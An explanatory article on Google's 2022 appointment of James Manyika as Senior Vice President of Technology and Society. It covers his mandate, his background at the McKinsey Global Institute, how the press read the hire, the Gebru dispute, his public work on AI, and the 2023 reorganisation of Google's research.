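# Google's Technology &amp; Society post and the 2022 appointment of James Manyika

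## What did Google announce in January 2022, and whom did it hire?

In January 2022, Google created the post of Senior Vice President of Technology and Society and gave it to James Manyika, a Zimbabwean-American computer scientist and consultant. Until then, he had led the McKinsey Global Institute (MGI), the economic research arm of the consultancy McKinsey & Company. Senior vice president is a top executive rank at Google, and Manyika reported directly to Sundar Pichai, chief executive of both Google and its parent company, Alphabet. In later years, Technology & Society was also the name of a team under the person who holds the post.

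The news came out on Monday 24 January 2022 through statements Google gave to reporters. Protocol, a technology news site, published a short bulletin that day, which the Zimbabwean newspaper NewsDay reprinted. Engadget, in *Google's new senior VP will explore technology's impact on society*, credited the news to Ina Fried of Axios and added details it had received from Google. The next morning, Axios (2022) ran a single sentence in its newsletter's column of job changes, describing "a new role reporting to CEO Sundar Pichai". The research firm Forrester, in *Managing Technology's Impact On Society*, also credited Axios and Protocol. None of this coverage refers to a Google blog post or press release. The record of the role's mandate is therefore mostly reporters' paraphrase of what Google told them, with very few direct quotations, so its exact wording cannot support a close interpretation.

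Pichai's statement focused more on Manyika than on the job. He said he was "thrilled" that Manyika was joining Google's leadership team, and that Manyika had "spent decades working at the intersection of technology and society" and had advised businesses, universities and governments. Kent Walker, who ran global affairs, Google's legal, lobbying and public policy organisation, also made a statement. Karombo (2022), in *Zimbabwean James Manyika to head up Google's tech dept*, quoted him on Manyika's grasp of "the interplay of technology with our societies, our economies, and our planet". The new post's subject was close to Walker's area of work, but Manyika reported to Pichai rather than to global affairs.

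### The stated mandate

A Google spokesperson told Protocol that Manyika would work on "shaping and sharing" the company's view of how technology affects society, the economy and the planet. The phrase covers working out Google's position on subjects such as automation and employment, which is mostly an internal job, and presenting that position to people outside the company, but not changing what Google builds.

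The list of subjects varies by outlet. Protocol gave three: the future of work, sustainability and the impact of AI. Engadget gave the same three and mentioned others without naming them. Two trade publications, Consulting.us in *McKinsey partner James Manyika joins Google as head of tech and society* (2022) and Business Chief in *Meet Google's first head of tech and society, James Manyika*, added the digital economy and computing infrastructure. The Broad Institute's *James Manyika*, a biography from the biomedical research centre on whose board he sits, lists the same five. The wording in these three sources is so similar that it probably came from Google, in which case Protocol and Engadget shortened the list. No version includes misinformation, privacy or antitrust, which Engadget named as sources of pressure on the company at the time.

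Engadget also gave the only account of how Manyika would work. He would deal with people inside and outside Google, help build the company's leadership on the effects of technology, and focus on top-level, longer-term initiatives. This suggests that the job was somewhat removed from the routine work of launching products.

### What Google did not announce

Google did not give a staff size or budget, or name any existing team that would move under Manyika. It also did not say that he could approve, delay or stop a product, or that he would take part in decisions about the safety of AI systems.

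This silence is weak evidence, because companies seldom put headcounts in a hiring notice, and an executive who sits on the leadership team and answers to the chief executive can sway decisions without written power to do so. Manyika's own later description is more useful. *Google SVP says A.I. breakthroughs are accelerating* (Robison, 2022) reports that he told a Fortune conference in December 2022 that his job was "not so much to monitor, but to work with our teams" so that Google built useful technology and built it responsibly. This goes further than "shaping and sharing", because it puts him alongside the people who make products, but it still describes a collaborator. He may have been able to hold up a launch, but nothing Google said in public suggests that he could.

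Some press reports described the post as larger than what Google had announced. Karombo wrote that Manyika would lead Google's "tech and society department". Consulting.us and Business Chief called him "head of tech and society", a weaker claim that doesn't specify what he headed. Google had announced one executive, his title and his boss, not a standing department or division with its own staff and budget. Axios's word "role" is accurate, as is "newly-created position", the phrase in *James Manyika*, McKinsey's biography of its former employee.

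It is easier now than it was in 2022 to mistake Manyika's appointment for the founding of a division, because Google later had a team called technology and society. By 2026, Manyika ran that team along with Google's research and labs operations, according to Platformer's *Google's James Manyika is betting that doomers are wrong about AI*. He did not take on Google Research, the company's broad computer science division, until April 2023.

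### Manyika before Google

Manyika trained as an engineer. For his undergraduate thesis at the University of Zimbabwe, he modelled an artificial neural network, and he told Platformer that the work became his first published paper, in 1993. He went to Oxford as a Rhodes Scholar and earned master's degrees in mathematics and computer science and a doctorate in AI and robotics, which McKinsey also lists under electrical engineering. In 1994, he and the roboticist Hugh Durrant-Whyte published a book on decentralised data fusion, the problem of how a network of sensors can combine its readings without a central computer. He also held a research fellowship at Balliol College, served on Oxford's engineering faculty and was a visiting scientist at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory.

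He then became a consultant at McKinsey, where he stayed for more than 25 years according to the Broad Institute, or 28 according to Consulting.us and Engadget. For over two decades he worked from Silicon Valley, advising the chief executives and founders of large technology companies on strategy, growth and products. McKinsey does not name these clients. In 2009 he became chairman and director of MGI, which he ran for 13 years, and from 2016 he also sat on McKinsey's board. The person Google chose to develop its view of technology's effects on society had therefore studied those effects while advising technology companies for much of the same period.

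Manyika had also advised governments. President Barack Obama made him vice chair of the Global Development Council, a White House advisory body, where he served from December 2012 until 2017. Two US commerce secretaries appointed him to advisory boards for innovation and the digital economy. He resigned from the digital economy board in August 2017 over President Donald Trump's comments on the violence in Charlottesville. Two years later, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, named him co-chair of the state's Future of Work Commission with Mary Kay Henry, a trade union leader. In its March 2021 report, the commission urged California to do more about pay inequality and working conditions by 2030.

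Manyika already had a connection to Alphabet, Google's parent company. McKinsey lists him as a research fellow of DeepMind, the London AI laboratory that Alphabet already owned when Google hired him.

McKinsey sorts his publications under headings for AI and digitisation, the future of work, globalisation, and productivity and growth. These clearly cover AI, the future of work and the digital economy, which are three of the five subjects on Google's list. The other two, sustainability and computing infrastructure, have no heading of their own. In 2019 he also wrote about bias in AI systems for MGI and *Harvard Business Review*. Of all his writing, this is closest to what Google calls Responsible AI, which is work on the fairness, safety and social effects of its systems.

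### MGI's 2017 research on automation

The best example of the work Manyika was known for is *A future that works*, a report on automation, employment and productivity that he and colleagues at MGI published in January 2017. It examined how much of the world's paid work machines could do. Its main contribution was to analyse individual activities instead of whole occupations. MGI argued that occupations are too coarse a unit because each one is a bundle of activities, some far easier to automate than others.

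In a slide deck of the same title, *A future that works*, Kane (2017) explained how McKinsey did the analysis. McKinsey broke about 800 occupations down into about 2,000 distinct work activities, such as greeting customers in a retail salesperson's job. The analysts then identified the capabilities each activity requires, including physical ones, such as fine motor skills, navigation and mobility, and social and emotional ones, such as sensing what another person feels and responding to it. They counted an activity as technically automatable if existing technology could supply the capabilities it needs.

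In its summary of the research, the McKinsey Global Institute estimated that existing technology could automate about half of the activities people are paid to do, but fewer than 5 percent of occupations in full. The activities that could be automated were largely physical work in predictable settings and collecting and processing data. Managing people, applying expertise and dealing with stakeholders were the hardest to automate. Another McKinsey Global Institute summary specifies "activities (not jobs)", presumably because readers kept confusing the two.

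The two numbers don't contradict each other because they measure different things. The first is roughly the average share of an occupation's activities that a machine can perform, taken across all work. The second counts the occupations in which a machine can perform every activity. In an economy where machines can do exactly half of every job, the average is 50 percent and no occupation is fully automatable. In an economy where machines can do everything in half of the jobs and nothing in the rest, the average is also 50 percent, but half of all occupations could disappear. These two economies call for very different policies, and the average alone isn't enough to tell them apart.

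MGI's evidence pointed towards the first. An earlier McKinsey article, *Four fundamentals of workplace automation*, estimated that machines could do at least 30 percent of the activities in about 60 percent of occupations. It gave the example of mortgage-loan officers, an occupation that would survive, but with much less time spent on routine paperwork and more on reviewing exceptions.

Workers may still lose their jobs when software takes over only part of what they do. If it takes over half of loan officers' work, a bank may keep the job title but need fewer of them, or it may lend more and keep them all. The 2017 percentages can't be used to predict which will happen, because they measure what was technically possible with that year's technology and leave out what employers would find worth doing. MGI examined the effects on employment in a second report that November, *Jobs lost, jobs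 gained*. Manyika still summarises its message, as he did for Platformer, by saying that some jobs decline, some grow, and many more change.

Later accounts often blur the figures. In the Platformer interview, Casey Newton told Manyika that MGI had found about 50 percent of tasks and "only about 10%" of occupations to be automatable, which is at least double the figure MGI published for occupations. Manyika did not correct him, but said that the share of occupations in which some 90 percent of tasks are automatable was still under 10 percent. The 2017 result used a stricter threshold of 100 percent, so his answer neither confirms nor revises it. He said the number of fully automatable jobs stays low even as machines can do more tasks because many tasks are coupled, and if a machine can do only one of a pair, the other limits the speed of the work.

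MGI, which Manyika no longer heads, has since estimated that current AI and robotics could automate 57 percent of hours worked in the United States if companies redesigned their workflows around the technology, Furney reported for the trade site HRreview. The 2017 figure of 50 percent covered activities worldwide rather than hours in one country, so the difference between the two is not a reliable measure of how far the technology has advanced.

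## How did the press and researchers read the hire?

Most press interpretations of the hire in January and February 2022 came from two short articles, one in Protocol and one in Engadget. Other outlets reused their reasoning, so agreement among several articles may reflect only one opinion. ZimLive, a Zimbabwean news site, published whole sentences from Protocol's article almost unchanged and without credit.

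### An answer to criticism

Engadget treated the post as a reply to Google's critics. Large technology companies had long faced accusations of harming society, it wrote, and Google "thinks it can address those criticisms more directly". Engadget pointed to pressure from antitrust suits, tougher regulation, protests over the treatment of employees, and complaints about misinformation and privacy. Manyika would not necessarily change all of Google's behaviour, it said, but a better-informed view inside the company might make a cultural or political backlash less likely.

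Google was under heavy legal pressure. On 20 October 2020, the US Department of Justice and eleven states filed a complaint accusing Google of illegally protecting a monopoly in internet search, partly by paying phone makers and browser companies to make it the default. That December, Texas and nine other states sued over Google's advertising technology, and a day later Colorado led a larger group of states in a second suit over search. In July 2021, three dozen states and the District of Columbia sued over the Play Store, Google's shop for Android apps. On 20 January 2022, the Senate Judiciary Committee voted to advance the American Innovation and Choice Online Act, a bill to stop the largest platforms from favouring their own products. Four days later, on the day the hire became public, four attorneys general sued Google over how it collected people's location data.

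The timing of the hire is poor evidence of its purpose, because a senior appointment in almost any month after October 2020 would have fallen close to a lawsuit or a hearing. Engadget also gave no source for what Google "thinks". Pichai and Walker praised Manyika's experience in their statements and didn't mention critics, and the subjects Google gave him don't cover most of the complaints on Engadget's list.

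Two details favour Engadget's reading. Half of the job was to share Google's views, which is work aimed at outsiders. And Walker, who publicly welcomed Manyika, ran the organisation that was defending the company in court and in Congress. Google probably wanted a credible person to speak for it on these subjects, but that doesn't show that it created the post because of its critics, and no one at Google said it did.

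Later articles were less cautious than Engadget's. Consulting.us and Business Chief both listed the antitrust suits, tougher regulation and employee complaints in the same order as Engadget, which suggests they took the list from it. Consulting.us added radicalisation, bullying, depression and damage to democratic institutions, which it blamed on the internet and social media generally. In *Meet James Manyika, Google's first senior VP for tech and society*, published on the news site Face2Face Africa in March, Ebuka (2023) wrote that the appointment "is seen as a bid" to reduce the backlash, but didn't say who saw it that way. Engadget had written only that Manyika "could" have this effect, so a guess about consequences had become a statement about motive without any new evidence.

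Forrester, which advises technology executives, reached a similar view. Its analyst cited hostile headlines, falling consumer trust, congressional hearings and proposed laws, and said it was no surprise that large technology companies felt pressure to address their role in society. Forrester took the hire as a sign that these companies were trying to consider their effects as a whole. It also predicted that ordinary businesses would create jobs like Manyika's or give the same duties to their existing technology chiefs. The article ends by promoting a Forrester conference session and a report on responsible technology, so the firm stood to gain if its clients believed that prediction.

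In South African coverage, Karombo cited unnamed market analysts who said Google had made the appointment because technology was "moving into the metaverse environment". The analysts also listed virtual reality, blockchain and 5G. Google did not mention any of these in what it said about the job.

### An unusual post

Protocol focused more on the type of job. In the bulletin that NewsDay reprinted, it said leaders for "the intersection of tech and society" were not particularly common at large technology companies. It described two existing posts, Microsoft's global head of Tech for Social Impact and Twitter's head of Social Impact and Public Policy, as philanthropic, and said Google's post "appears to be more broadly an examination" of how technology affects daily life. Consulting.us and Business Chief repeated the contrast.

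Protocol's distinction between Manyika's job and philanthropic ones fits the subject matter, since automation and employment, computing infrastructure and the digital economy are not charitable causes. But Protocol was comparing job titles, and one of its two philanthropic examples has "public policy" in its name. Forrester made a closer comparison, with the Office of Ethical and Humane Use of Technology at Salesforce, the business software company. That office worked on building ethics into design, on rules for how customers may use the products, and on accessibility. Its remit was narrower than Manyika's but dealt more directly with the company's products.

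Manyika's post also began to overlap with philanthropy fairly soon. In September 2022 he announced $25 million for non-profit groups and social enterprises that use AI, along with teams of Google staff on loan through Google.org, the company's charitable arm. His post was broader than the jobs at Microsoft and Twitter but included some of the same work.

### The economist and the Zimbabwean

Reporters agreed that Manyika suited the job. Protocol noted that MGI's work on technology, productivity and labour markets matched the new role. Business Chief called him "the perfect fit", and Engadget wrote that if anyone was likely to know technology's broader effects, "it's him".

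The post does match MGI's research, but that match doesn't fit well with the idea that Google was answering its critics. MGI studied how technology affects work and growth, while the complaints Engadget listed were about market power, privacy, misinformation and Google's treatment of its own staff. If Google mainly wanted to answer those complaints, a competition lawyer or a privacy scholar would have been a more natural hire. Hiring Manyika makes more sense if Google wanted someone to think and speak about AI and the economy. None of these articles discussed whether two decades of advising technology companies might limit his independence in judging their effects, and Business Chief listed that work among his credentials.

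African outlets presented the hire as a personal achievement. Karombo's headline opened with the word "Zimbabwean", and ZimLive called Manyika "Harare-born". In *Get to know James Manyika, the Zimbabwean tech expert*, Mubarik (2022) wrote for Face2Face Africa that he had "just made history at Google". Manyika was the first person to hold the post, which was new. Mubarik relied on Engadget for details of the job. A Zimbabwean joining the leadership team of one of the world's largest companies was news in itself, and these articles mostly did not discuss Google's motive.

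### Google's disputes over AI ethics

None of these early articles mentions Timnit Gebru, the computer scientist whose departure from Google in December 2020 had become the best-known dispute in AI ethics. Kahn (2022) made the connection later in a Fortune article, *Google launches $25 million A.I. sustainability effort with UN*, writing that Google hired Manyika while trying to repair its image over technology ethics and racial diversity with the public and its own employees.

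The trouble Kahn had in mind began with Gebru's departure, but an earlier Google effort on AI ethics had also failed. On 26 March 2019, Walker announced the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, a group of eight outsiders who would advise the company on the ethics of AI. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against one member, Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her statements about transgender people and immigrants. Another member, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, withdrew. Google dissolved the council on 4 April.

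Gebru co-led Google's Ethical AI team, where she was "a prominent insider voice", according to the Associated Press' *Ex-Google AI skeptic Timnit Gebru starts anew* (2022). In 2020 she and several co-authors, including the linguist Emily Bender, wrote a paper on the dangers of large language models, the systems trained on huge amounts of text that now power chatbots. They warned that such models absorb racial and gender stereotypes from their training text, can mislead people who take the output for human writing, and use a lot of energy. Simonite (2021), in *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru*, described a last-minute video meeting in late November at which an executive, Megan Kacholia, left Gebru in tears by ordering that the paper be withdrawn or the names of Google employees be taken off it.

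Google and Gebru disagree about what happened next. Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research, told staff that the paper "didn't meet our bar for publication". He said it ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased, and that the authors had given reviewers one day instead of the required two weeks. He said Gebru then set conditions for staying, including being told the names of everyone consulted about the paper, and wrote that she would otherwise leave on a date to be agreed. Google took this as a resignation. Gebru said she had not resigned and that Google had fired her, cutting off her access while she was on holiday. Her colleagues said Google often approved papers at equally short notice.

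In both accounts, Gebru set conditions and raised the possibility of leaving. The accounts differ on whether that amounted to resigning and whether the review of the paper was ordinary. She had offered to discuss a departure date, but Google ended her employment at once, which is hard to reconcile with a plain resignation. MIT Technology Review (2020) wrote that Google "forced out" Gebru, and reported that over 2,600 Google employees and 4,300 outsiders had signed a protest petition by 15 December. According to Kahn, Pichai apologised and acknowledged that Google's conduct had made some people at the company doubt whether they belonged there.

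In February 2021 Google reorganised its responsible AI research. Silicon Republic's *Google VP Marian Croak named head of responsible AI research* (2021) reported on 19 February that Croak, an engineer with more than 200 patents who had been a vice-president at Google for six years, would oversee it. The same day, Google dismissed Margaret Mitchell, who had led the Ethical AI team with Gebru. Google said she had broken its code of conduct and security rules by moving confidential documents out of its systems. Mitchell said she had been trying to raise concerns about discrimination and Gebru's firing.

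These disputes were still in the news when Google hired Manyika. Time's *Timnit Gebru on Not Waiting for Big Tech to Fix AI* (2022) appeared six days before the announcement and presented Gebru's argument that people should ask who has the power to decide AI's future, as well as whether a given system is biased. A search found no 2022 reactions to the hire from AI ethics or AI safety researchers.

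Kahn's reading is therefore plausible, but he cited no source at Google for it, and he mentioned the hire and the image problem together without saying that one caused the other. He also noted that Manyika and Croak are both Black, and that Gebru had been one of the few Black women in Google's research division. Neither Pichai nor Walker mentioned diversity in his statement. Manyika told Kahn it was "unfortunate" that Gebru "ended up leaving Google under the circumstances", and that perhaps Google could have handled it differently. He did not work there at the time, and he did not say whether she quit or Google fired her, which is disputed.

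### The "AI ethicist" label

The day after Google announced the $25 million, Hummel wrote in *Providing a Soul for A.I*, on the business site Leaders.com, that Manyika was "Google's newest artificial intelligence (AI) ethicist" and was helping to oversee ethical issues in AI models. Nothing in the mandate supports this, and Manyika was not in the line of command for that work. According to Kahn's article, Hummel's main source, the teams working on ethics and Responsible AI reported to Croak, who reported to Dean.

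Manyika (2022) gave a similar description the same week in *Our commitment on using AI to accelerate progress on global development goals*, where he wrote that his function aimed to connect "research, people and ideas across Google" to improve its technology's effect on society. That December, Robison reported him describing the job as working with Google's teams so that they build things responsibly. This work involves ethical judgement, so the label has some basis, but it is wrong as a job title and credits Manyika with a responsibility that belonged to Croak.

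### Manyika's and Pichai's reasons

In an August 2023 Washington Post profile, *Google's AI ambassador walks a fine line between hype and doom*, Gerrit De Vynck reported that Manyika had wanted to return to AI research and that Pichai had tried to recruit him before.

By then Manyika was in charge of Google Research, so a story about going back to research suited his job. But he had talked in similar terms long before he got that job. In April 2022 Reid Hoffman, a friend of Manyika's and a partner at the venture capital firm Greylock, asked him in a public Greylock interview what he would be doing at Google. Manyika said the role felt almost like a continuation of his earlier interests. He planned to spend much of his time on research and with Google's AI teams, and he named Jeff Dean and Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. He would also think about the company's next "bets and investments"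 and how they might affect society. He didn't mention lawsuits or critics in that answer, though a friend was unlikely to press him on them.

If Pichai had already tried to hire Manyika, the pressure of early 2022 is a weaker explanation for why Google wanted him, but it could still explain the form of the job. Pichai could have offered Manyika, a computer scientist who missed research, a place in a research division. Instead, he created a post with "society" in its title.

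Manyika came closer to Engadget's reading in his conversation with Hoffman than Google did in any official statement. He argued that the people who build AI care about its ethics and debate them seriously, but that the public can't see those debates and so assumes that profit drives everything. In September he told Kahn much the same about Google's internal discussions: "I wish the outside world knew more about that." On this view, part of Google's problem was that outsiders didn't know how carefully it worked, and an executive who shared its thinking could help. Gebru's complaint was different, because she had tried to publish her side of one of those debates and Google had told her to withdraw it.

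## What did Manyika do in the post before April 2023?

De Vynck called the job "part ambassador and part internal strategist". Manyika carried Google's message to academics, think tanks, journalists and government officials, and he told Google's executives how their technology was affecting people outside the company. AI was only one of his subjects when he joined, and according to Robison it was still only part of the role in December 2022, but almost all of his public work before April 2023 was about AI. His work as ambassador is much better documented, because interviews and grants leave records and advice to a chief executive doesn't, so it is hard to say which half of the job took more of his time.

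### The Hoffman interview and *Daedalus*

Greylock published Reid Hoffman's interview with Manyika on 12 April 2022, less than three months after Google announced the hire. Much of it was economics he had brought from MGI. He argued, for instance, that technology that helps workers can still lower their pay, citing London's black cabs. Drivers once had to memorise the city's streets, but satellite navigation made that knowledge less valuable and let more people do the work, which hurt wages. He thought the immediate question was whether future jobs would pay enough, not whether there would be any.

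He also described a dispute among AI developers that would soon matter a great deal to Google. Some want to put systems into wide use and correct errors as they come to light, while others want to keep testing before they release anything. Manyika did not tell Hoffman which approach he favoured.

The next day, the American Academy of Arts and Sciences published an issue of its journal *Daedalus* on AI and society, its first on AI since 1988, with Manyika as guest editor. He recruited the authors and wrote the introduction, *Getting AI Right* (2022), and an afterword. Five of the ten sections cover the development of AI, and the other five cover its effects on society. The 25 essays include work by the Nobel laureate economist Michael Spence, executives from Microsoft and OpenAI, and Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who works on keeping AI compatible with human interests.

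The Academy had asked Manyika to edit the issue about a year earlier, before Google hired him, so it is better evidence of what he brought to the post than of what he did in it. Several authors had ties to Google. Jeff Dean and Blaise Agüera y Arcas worked there, Iason Gabriel worked at DeepMind, and Eric Schmidt was a former Google chief executive. Gebru and Bender did not contribute, although Manyika's introduction cited Bender as someone who doubts that language models understand anything.

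In an interview with Struntz (2022), *A Conversation with James Manyika on "AI & Society"*, Manyika said the issue did not fully explore the governance of AI itself, especially how to develop and use it safely and responsibly. Of the gaps he named, Google had the most at stake in this one.

### The National AI Advisory Committee

In April 2022 the U.S. Department of Commerce named Manyika vice chair of the National AI Advisory Committee, which advises the president on AI policy. Miriam Vogel, who runs the non-profit EqualAI, chaired it. The 27 members came from universities, companies, non-profits and civil society. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the department's standards agency, administered the committee. The department reported that Vogel and Manyika led a discussion at the first meeting, held that May.

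This appointment raises the question of a conflict of interest. The government wants advice that serves the public, but a senior executive owes loyalty to an employer whose costs and profits depend on government rules. Manyika's two roles overlapped unusually directly because part of his job was to convey Google's views to officials. By the summer of 2023, he and Kent Walker were meeting politicians in the United States and abroad about AI regulation, and Walker told De Vynck that Manyika had "been a very thoughtful external spokesperson for us". Manyika was still vice chair of the committee at the time, so an official could reasonably have wondered whether he was speaking as a Google executive or as a government adviser.

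Manyika had given Hoffman the best argument for having people like himself on such a committee. He said governments had led the development of nuclear technology and held the capabilities themselves, but private companies were leading the development of AI. He was also surprised by how little policymakers knew about how AI works. A committee without anyone from the industry would have known less about it. The risk was also limited because Manyika was one of 27 members, the department printed his employer's name next to his, and the committee could recommend policies but not adopt them.

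Still, a vice chair has more influence over a discussion than an ordinary member, and an expert's view counts for more when his listeners know little about the subject. A shared way of framing the problem, such as the assumption that good regulation leaves companies free to innovate, is harder to spot than a plain favour to Google. Google took that position in a January 2023 paper that called for rules that encourage innovation while reducing risks. The paper also listed Google's contributions to the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide to handling AI risks from NIST, the agency that ran Manyika's committee. An honest adviser could hold the same view of regulation without any thought of Google's profits, so this kind of conflict is difficult to detect from advice alone.

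### The $25 million for the UN goals

On 15 September 2022, as the UN General Assembly opened in New York, Manyika announced $25 million from Google for groups using AI to advance the Sustainable Development Goals. The 17 goals, which 193 countries adopted in 2015, cover economic growth, social inclusion and the environment. He predicted that the grants and Google's technical help would let recipients reach their aims in half the time or at half the cost, and said their projects would be open source.

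To justify this programme, Manyika cited research he had co-led before joining Google, which found that AI could help with all 17 goals. The programme also extended Google's AI for Social Good initiative, which predated his arrival and had supported more than 50 organisations since 2018.

Google.org provided the money. That month Manyika co-hosted a roundtable on the subject with Jacquelline Fuller, Google.org's president, and Amina Mohammed, the UN's deputy secretary-general, according to Google. He was clearly the programme's public face and one of its links to the UN. It's less clear how much he influenced its design or budget.

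The grants took a year to award. The Centre for Public Impact's *Google announces grantees for AI for the Global Goals Impact Challenge* (2023) reported that 15 organisations, out of hundreds of applicants, would share the $25 million, an average of about $1.7 million each. Google's *15 projects using AI to reach the UN's Global Goals* described one winner's plan to build machine learning tools that help rural midwives detect complications in newborn babies. The announcement couldn't show whether Manyika's prediction about time and cost was right, because the projects were only then receiving their money.

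### Defending Google's caution

In his interview with Kahn about the grants, Manyika took a side in the dispute he had outlined for Hoffman. He said Google had not released its most advanced language models to the public because it worried about misuse. He thought companies should study powerful systems first, rather than "throw them out into the world and see what happens".

Bender had suggested stopping the research itself, which Manyika did not want. His main example was translation. Luganda, spoken in East Africa, and Quechua, spoken in South America, have many speakers but little digitised text, and he said that translating them automatically would have been extremely hard before large language models. Giving up on the models would therefore hurt people who had much to gain from them. This is a good argument against a complete halt, but it doesn't show that the models behind chatbots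 were safe to release, and Manyika wasn't claiming at that point that they were.

Kahn also reported Manyika's evidence that Google's safeguards worked. In tests of LaMDA, then Google's most advanced chatbot, people flagged fewer than 0.01 percent of responses as toxic. That figure covers only offensive language. Manyika said Google's filters also checked for factual accuracy, but Kahn's article has no comparable figure for false statements, which turned out to be the more persistent problem.

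Google may also have had a commercial reason for its restraint. De Vynck pointed out that the company had used its AI to improve products that already made money, such as search, while holding back from selling the technology directly. A company in that position could wait, at least until a competitor released something similar.

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. On 5 December Manyika spoke at Fortune's Brainstorm AI conference in San Francisco, where he said AI came with "an extraordinary range of risks and challenges". He named its effects on the labour market, systems that don't work as expected, and deliberate misuse. He said many people in his position would welcome regulation, because companies had to think carefully about when to use AI and how to release it. He also said Google had a range of new AI products on the way. Robison's report of the talk includes no comment from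 him on ChatGPT.

### "Bold and responsible"

The best evidence of Manyika's work as a strategist is the phrase "bold and responsible". De Vynck reported that it came out of months of discussion between Manyika, Pichai and a small group of other executives, among them Dean, Marian Croak and Demis Hassabis. Google first used it in January 2023, in a note above the blog post introducing a paper, *Why we focus on AI (and to what end)*. All five signed the opening letter, with Manyika's name first.

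In the paper, Google explained why it develops AI, what it hopes to achieve, what could go wrong, how it tries to act responsibly, and why it thinks governments, researchers and users must share the work. It listed nine ways AI can do harm, including deployment "too early or with insufficient testing", misinformation, discrimination and greater inequality in the labour market. Google also wrote that it wanted its work on responsibility to help shape innovation that benefits people without slowing it down.

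These aims conflict whenever careful testing would delay a useful product. Google wrote that its 2018 AI Principles put safety and the avoidance of harm above business considerations, which implies that testing should come before an early release. But Google did not say how much testing is enough or who decides.

Manyika's influence on the paper is fairly easy to see. The phrase "getting AI right", the title of his *Daedalus* introduction, appears in it repeatedly. Five of the eleven links in the section on risks lead to the *Daedalus* issue or to essays in it. Another leads to a National Academies project on responsible computing whose committee included Manyika. Dean had also written for *Daedalus*, so the links don't prove that Manyika drafted the section, but they suggest that his work before and around the time he was hired shaped how Google described the dangers of AI.

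The Decoder, a trade publication, found the paper's timing more exciting than its content because it appeared less than two months after ChatGPT. ChatGPT's release may well explain why Google published when it did. It is a weaker explanation for the phrase, because the discussions had gone on for months by January and so probably began before the release.

### The response to ChatGPT

According to Fortune (2023), ChatGPT set off a "code red" at Google, where executives saw it as a threat to the search business. On 6 February 2023 Pichai announced Bard, a chatbot built on LaMDA. Google's promotional demonstration contained a factual error, and Alphabet's share price fell. Mollman (2023) reported in *Google's head of ChatGPT rival Bard reassures employees* that by early March the head of the project was telling staff that Bard was a collaborative AI service and "not search". Google opened Bard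 to the public later that month and labelled it an experiment.

Manyika's visible role in Bard's launch was to explain and defend it. In April he appeared on CBS's *60 Minutes*, as did Pichai, who openly discussed Bard's shortcomings. Fortune described this as a "PR offensive" by a company that usually avoided the press. Manyika later told De Vynck that Google had deliberately launched Bard with an older model that had gone through more training and adjustment, and had held back a more powerful but less proven one. He knew about the decision and agreed with it, but that doesn't establish that he helped make it.

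Google's position had nonetheless changed. In September, Manyika had presented the company as one that studied its strongest systems before letting the public use them. Six months later, it was offering the public an "experiment" and learning from the results, which is close to the approach of those who prefer to release early. Google kept some of its earlier caution by choosing an older model.

### The critics and Manyika's reply

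Rebecca Johnson, an AI ethics researcher at the University of Sydney who had been a visiting researcher at Google in 2022, asked De Vynck what "bold and responsible" meant and said that "it just sounds like a slogan". Her point was easy to believe, since Google's executives used the phrase in interviews about AI and the company repeated it in quarterly financial reports. A principle should rule something out, and it is hard to think of a product launch or delay that Google could not have described as bold and responsible.

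Tamara Kneese, a senior researcher at the non-profit Data & Society, objected more to Google's actions than to its rhetoric. She told De Vynck that Google's AI products, including Bard, were "already causing harm", and that large technology companies were asking for regulation while releasing products "with little to no oversight". De Vynck noted that Bard often made up information. A Washington Post investigation had also found that several chatbots, including Bard, recommended dangerous ways to lose weight, such as very low-calorie diets and cigarettes.

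Manyika had given his answer in May 2023, before either criticism appeared in the Post, at Google's developer conference and in a blog post, *Being bold on AI means being responsible from the start* (2023). He acknowledged a "natural tension" between being bold and being responsible, but argued that a company can stay bold in the long term only if it is responsible from the start. A year earlier, he had told Hoffman that biased, toxic or unexplained outputs erode public trust, and that people need to trust AI before it is used in medicine or transport. On that reasoning, releasing harmful products now would make it harder for a company to release ambitious ones later.

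This is a reasonable answer to anyone who thinks the two words contradict each other. It doesn't do much to answer Johnson's question, because it gives a reason to be responsible without saying what responsibility requires. It also depends on companies taking a long view, which competition discourages. A company that waits may lose users to a rival straight away, while the damage to trust from a bad launch comes later and may fall on the whole industry. Manyika told Marketplace in May that Google asks itself whether it should release a system and whether it has done everything it can to make it safe. Outsiders can't judge how strict this test is unless they know which products have failed it.

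His best reply to Johnson was that Bard ran on an older model, a specific choice in which Google gave something up to be cautious. He also told De Vynck that being bold "doesn't mean hurry up". But some months after the launch, The Information reported that legal reviews of new Bard features could take just a day, and that features that might once have taken a quarter to prepare now took a week. A quick review can still be careful, but the pace had startled some Google staff.

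The older model is a weaker answer to Kneese, who objected to Bard's effects on people already using it. Bard still gave them false information, and an argument about long-term benefits doesn't address that. To answer her, Google would have needed to show how often this happened and what it had done to reduce the harm.

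## How did the post change after April 2023?

On 20 April 2023, Pichai reorganised Google's AI research and put Manyika in charge of a research division. This was in addition to the work Manyika had done for the previous fifteen months, which was forming and presenting views about technology.

### The April 2023 reorganisation

Pichai merged the Brain team, a group of AI researchers inside Google Research, with DeepMind to form Google DeepMind, and Hassabis became its chief executive. The main aim was to build AI faster, and Fortune (2023) called the move Google's latest attempt to avoid falling behind in the AI race. In the company's announcement, *Google DeepMind*, Pichai and Hassabis said the merger would also help Google develop more capable systems "more safely and responsibly".

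Dean, who had led Google's research and AI work, moved out of management. According to ETCentric's *Google Restructures AI Research Units into Google DeepMind*, he became chief scientist of Google Research and Google DeepMind. His first project was a series of multimodal models, which work with images or sound as well as text.

Pichai made Manyika the new head of the rest of Google Research. According to the note that ETCentric quotes, its work ranged from algorithms and quantum computing to privacy, health, climate change and Responsible AI. In his message to staff (Google DeepMind, 2023), Hassabis praised a "fantastic partnership" with Pichai, Dean and Manyika, so Manyika probably had some part in planning the change.

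Pichai also wrote that Google Research would report to Manyika "along with his existing Tech & Society teams". Google had announced no such teams in January 2022, so Manyika must have gained them later. The note gives no headcount.

The reorganisation gave Manyika direct authority over Responsible AI research for the first time. In 2022, Marian Croak had overseen that work and reported to Dean. But the Brain researchers had moved to Hassabis's lab, which would build Google's most capable models, so Manyika supervised Responsible AI research from outside that lab.

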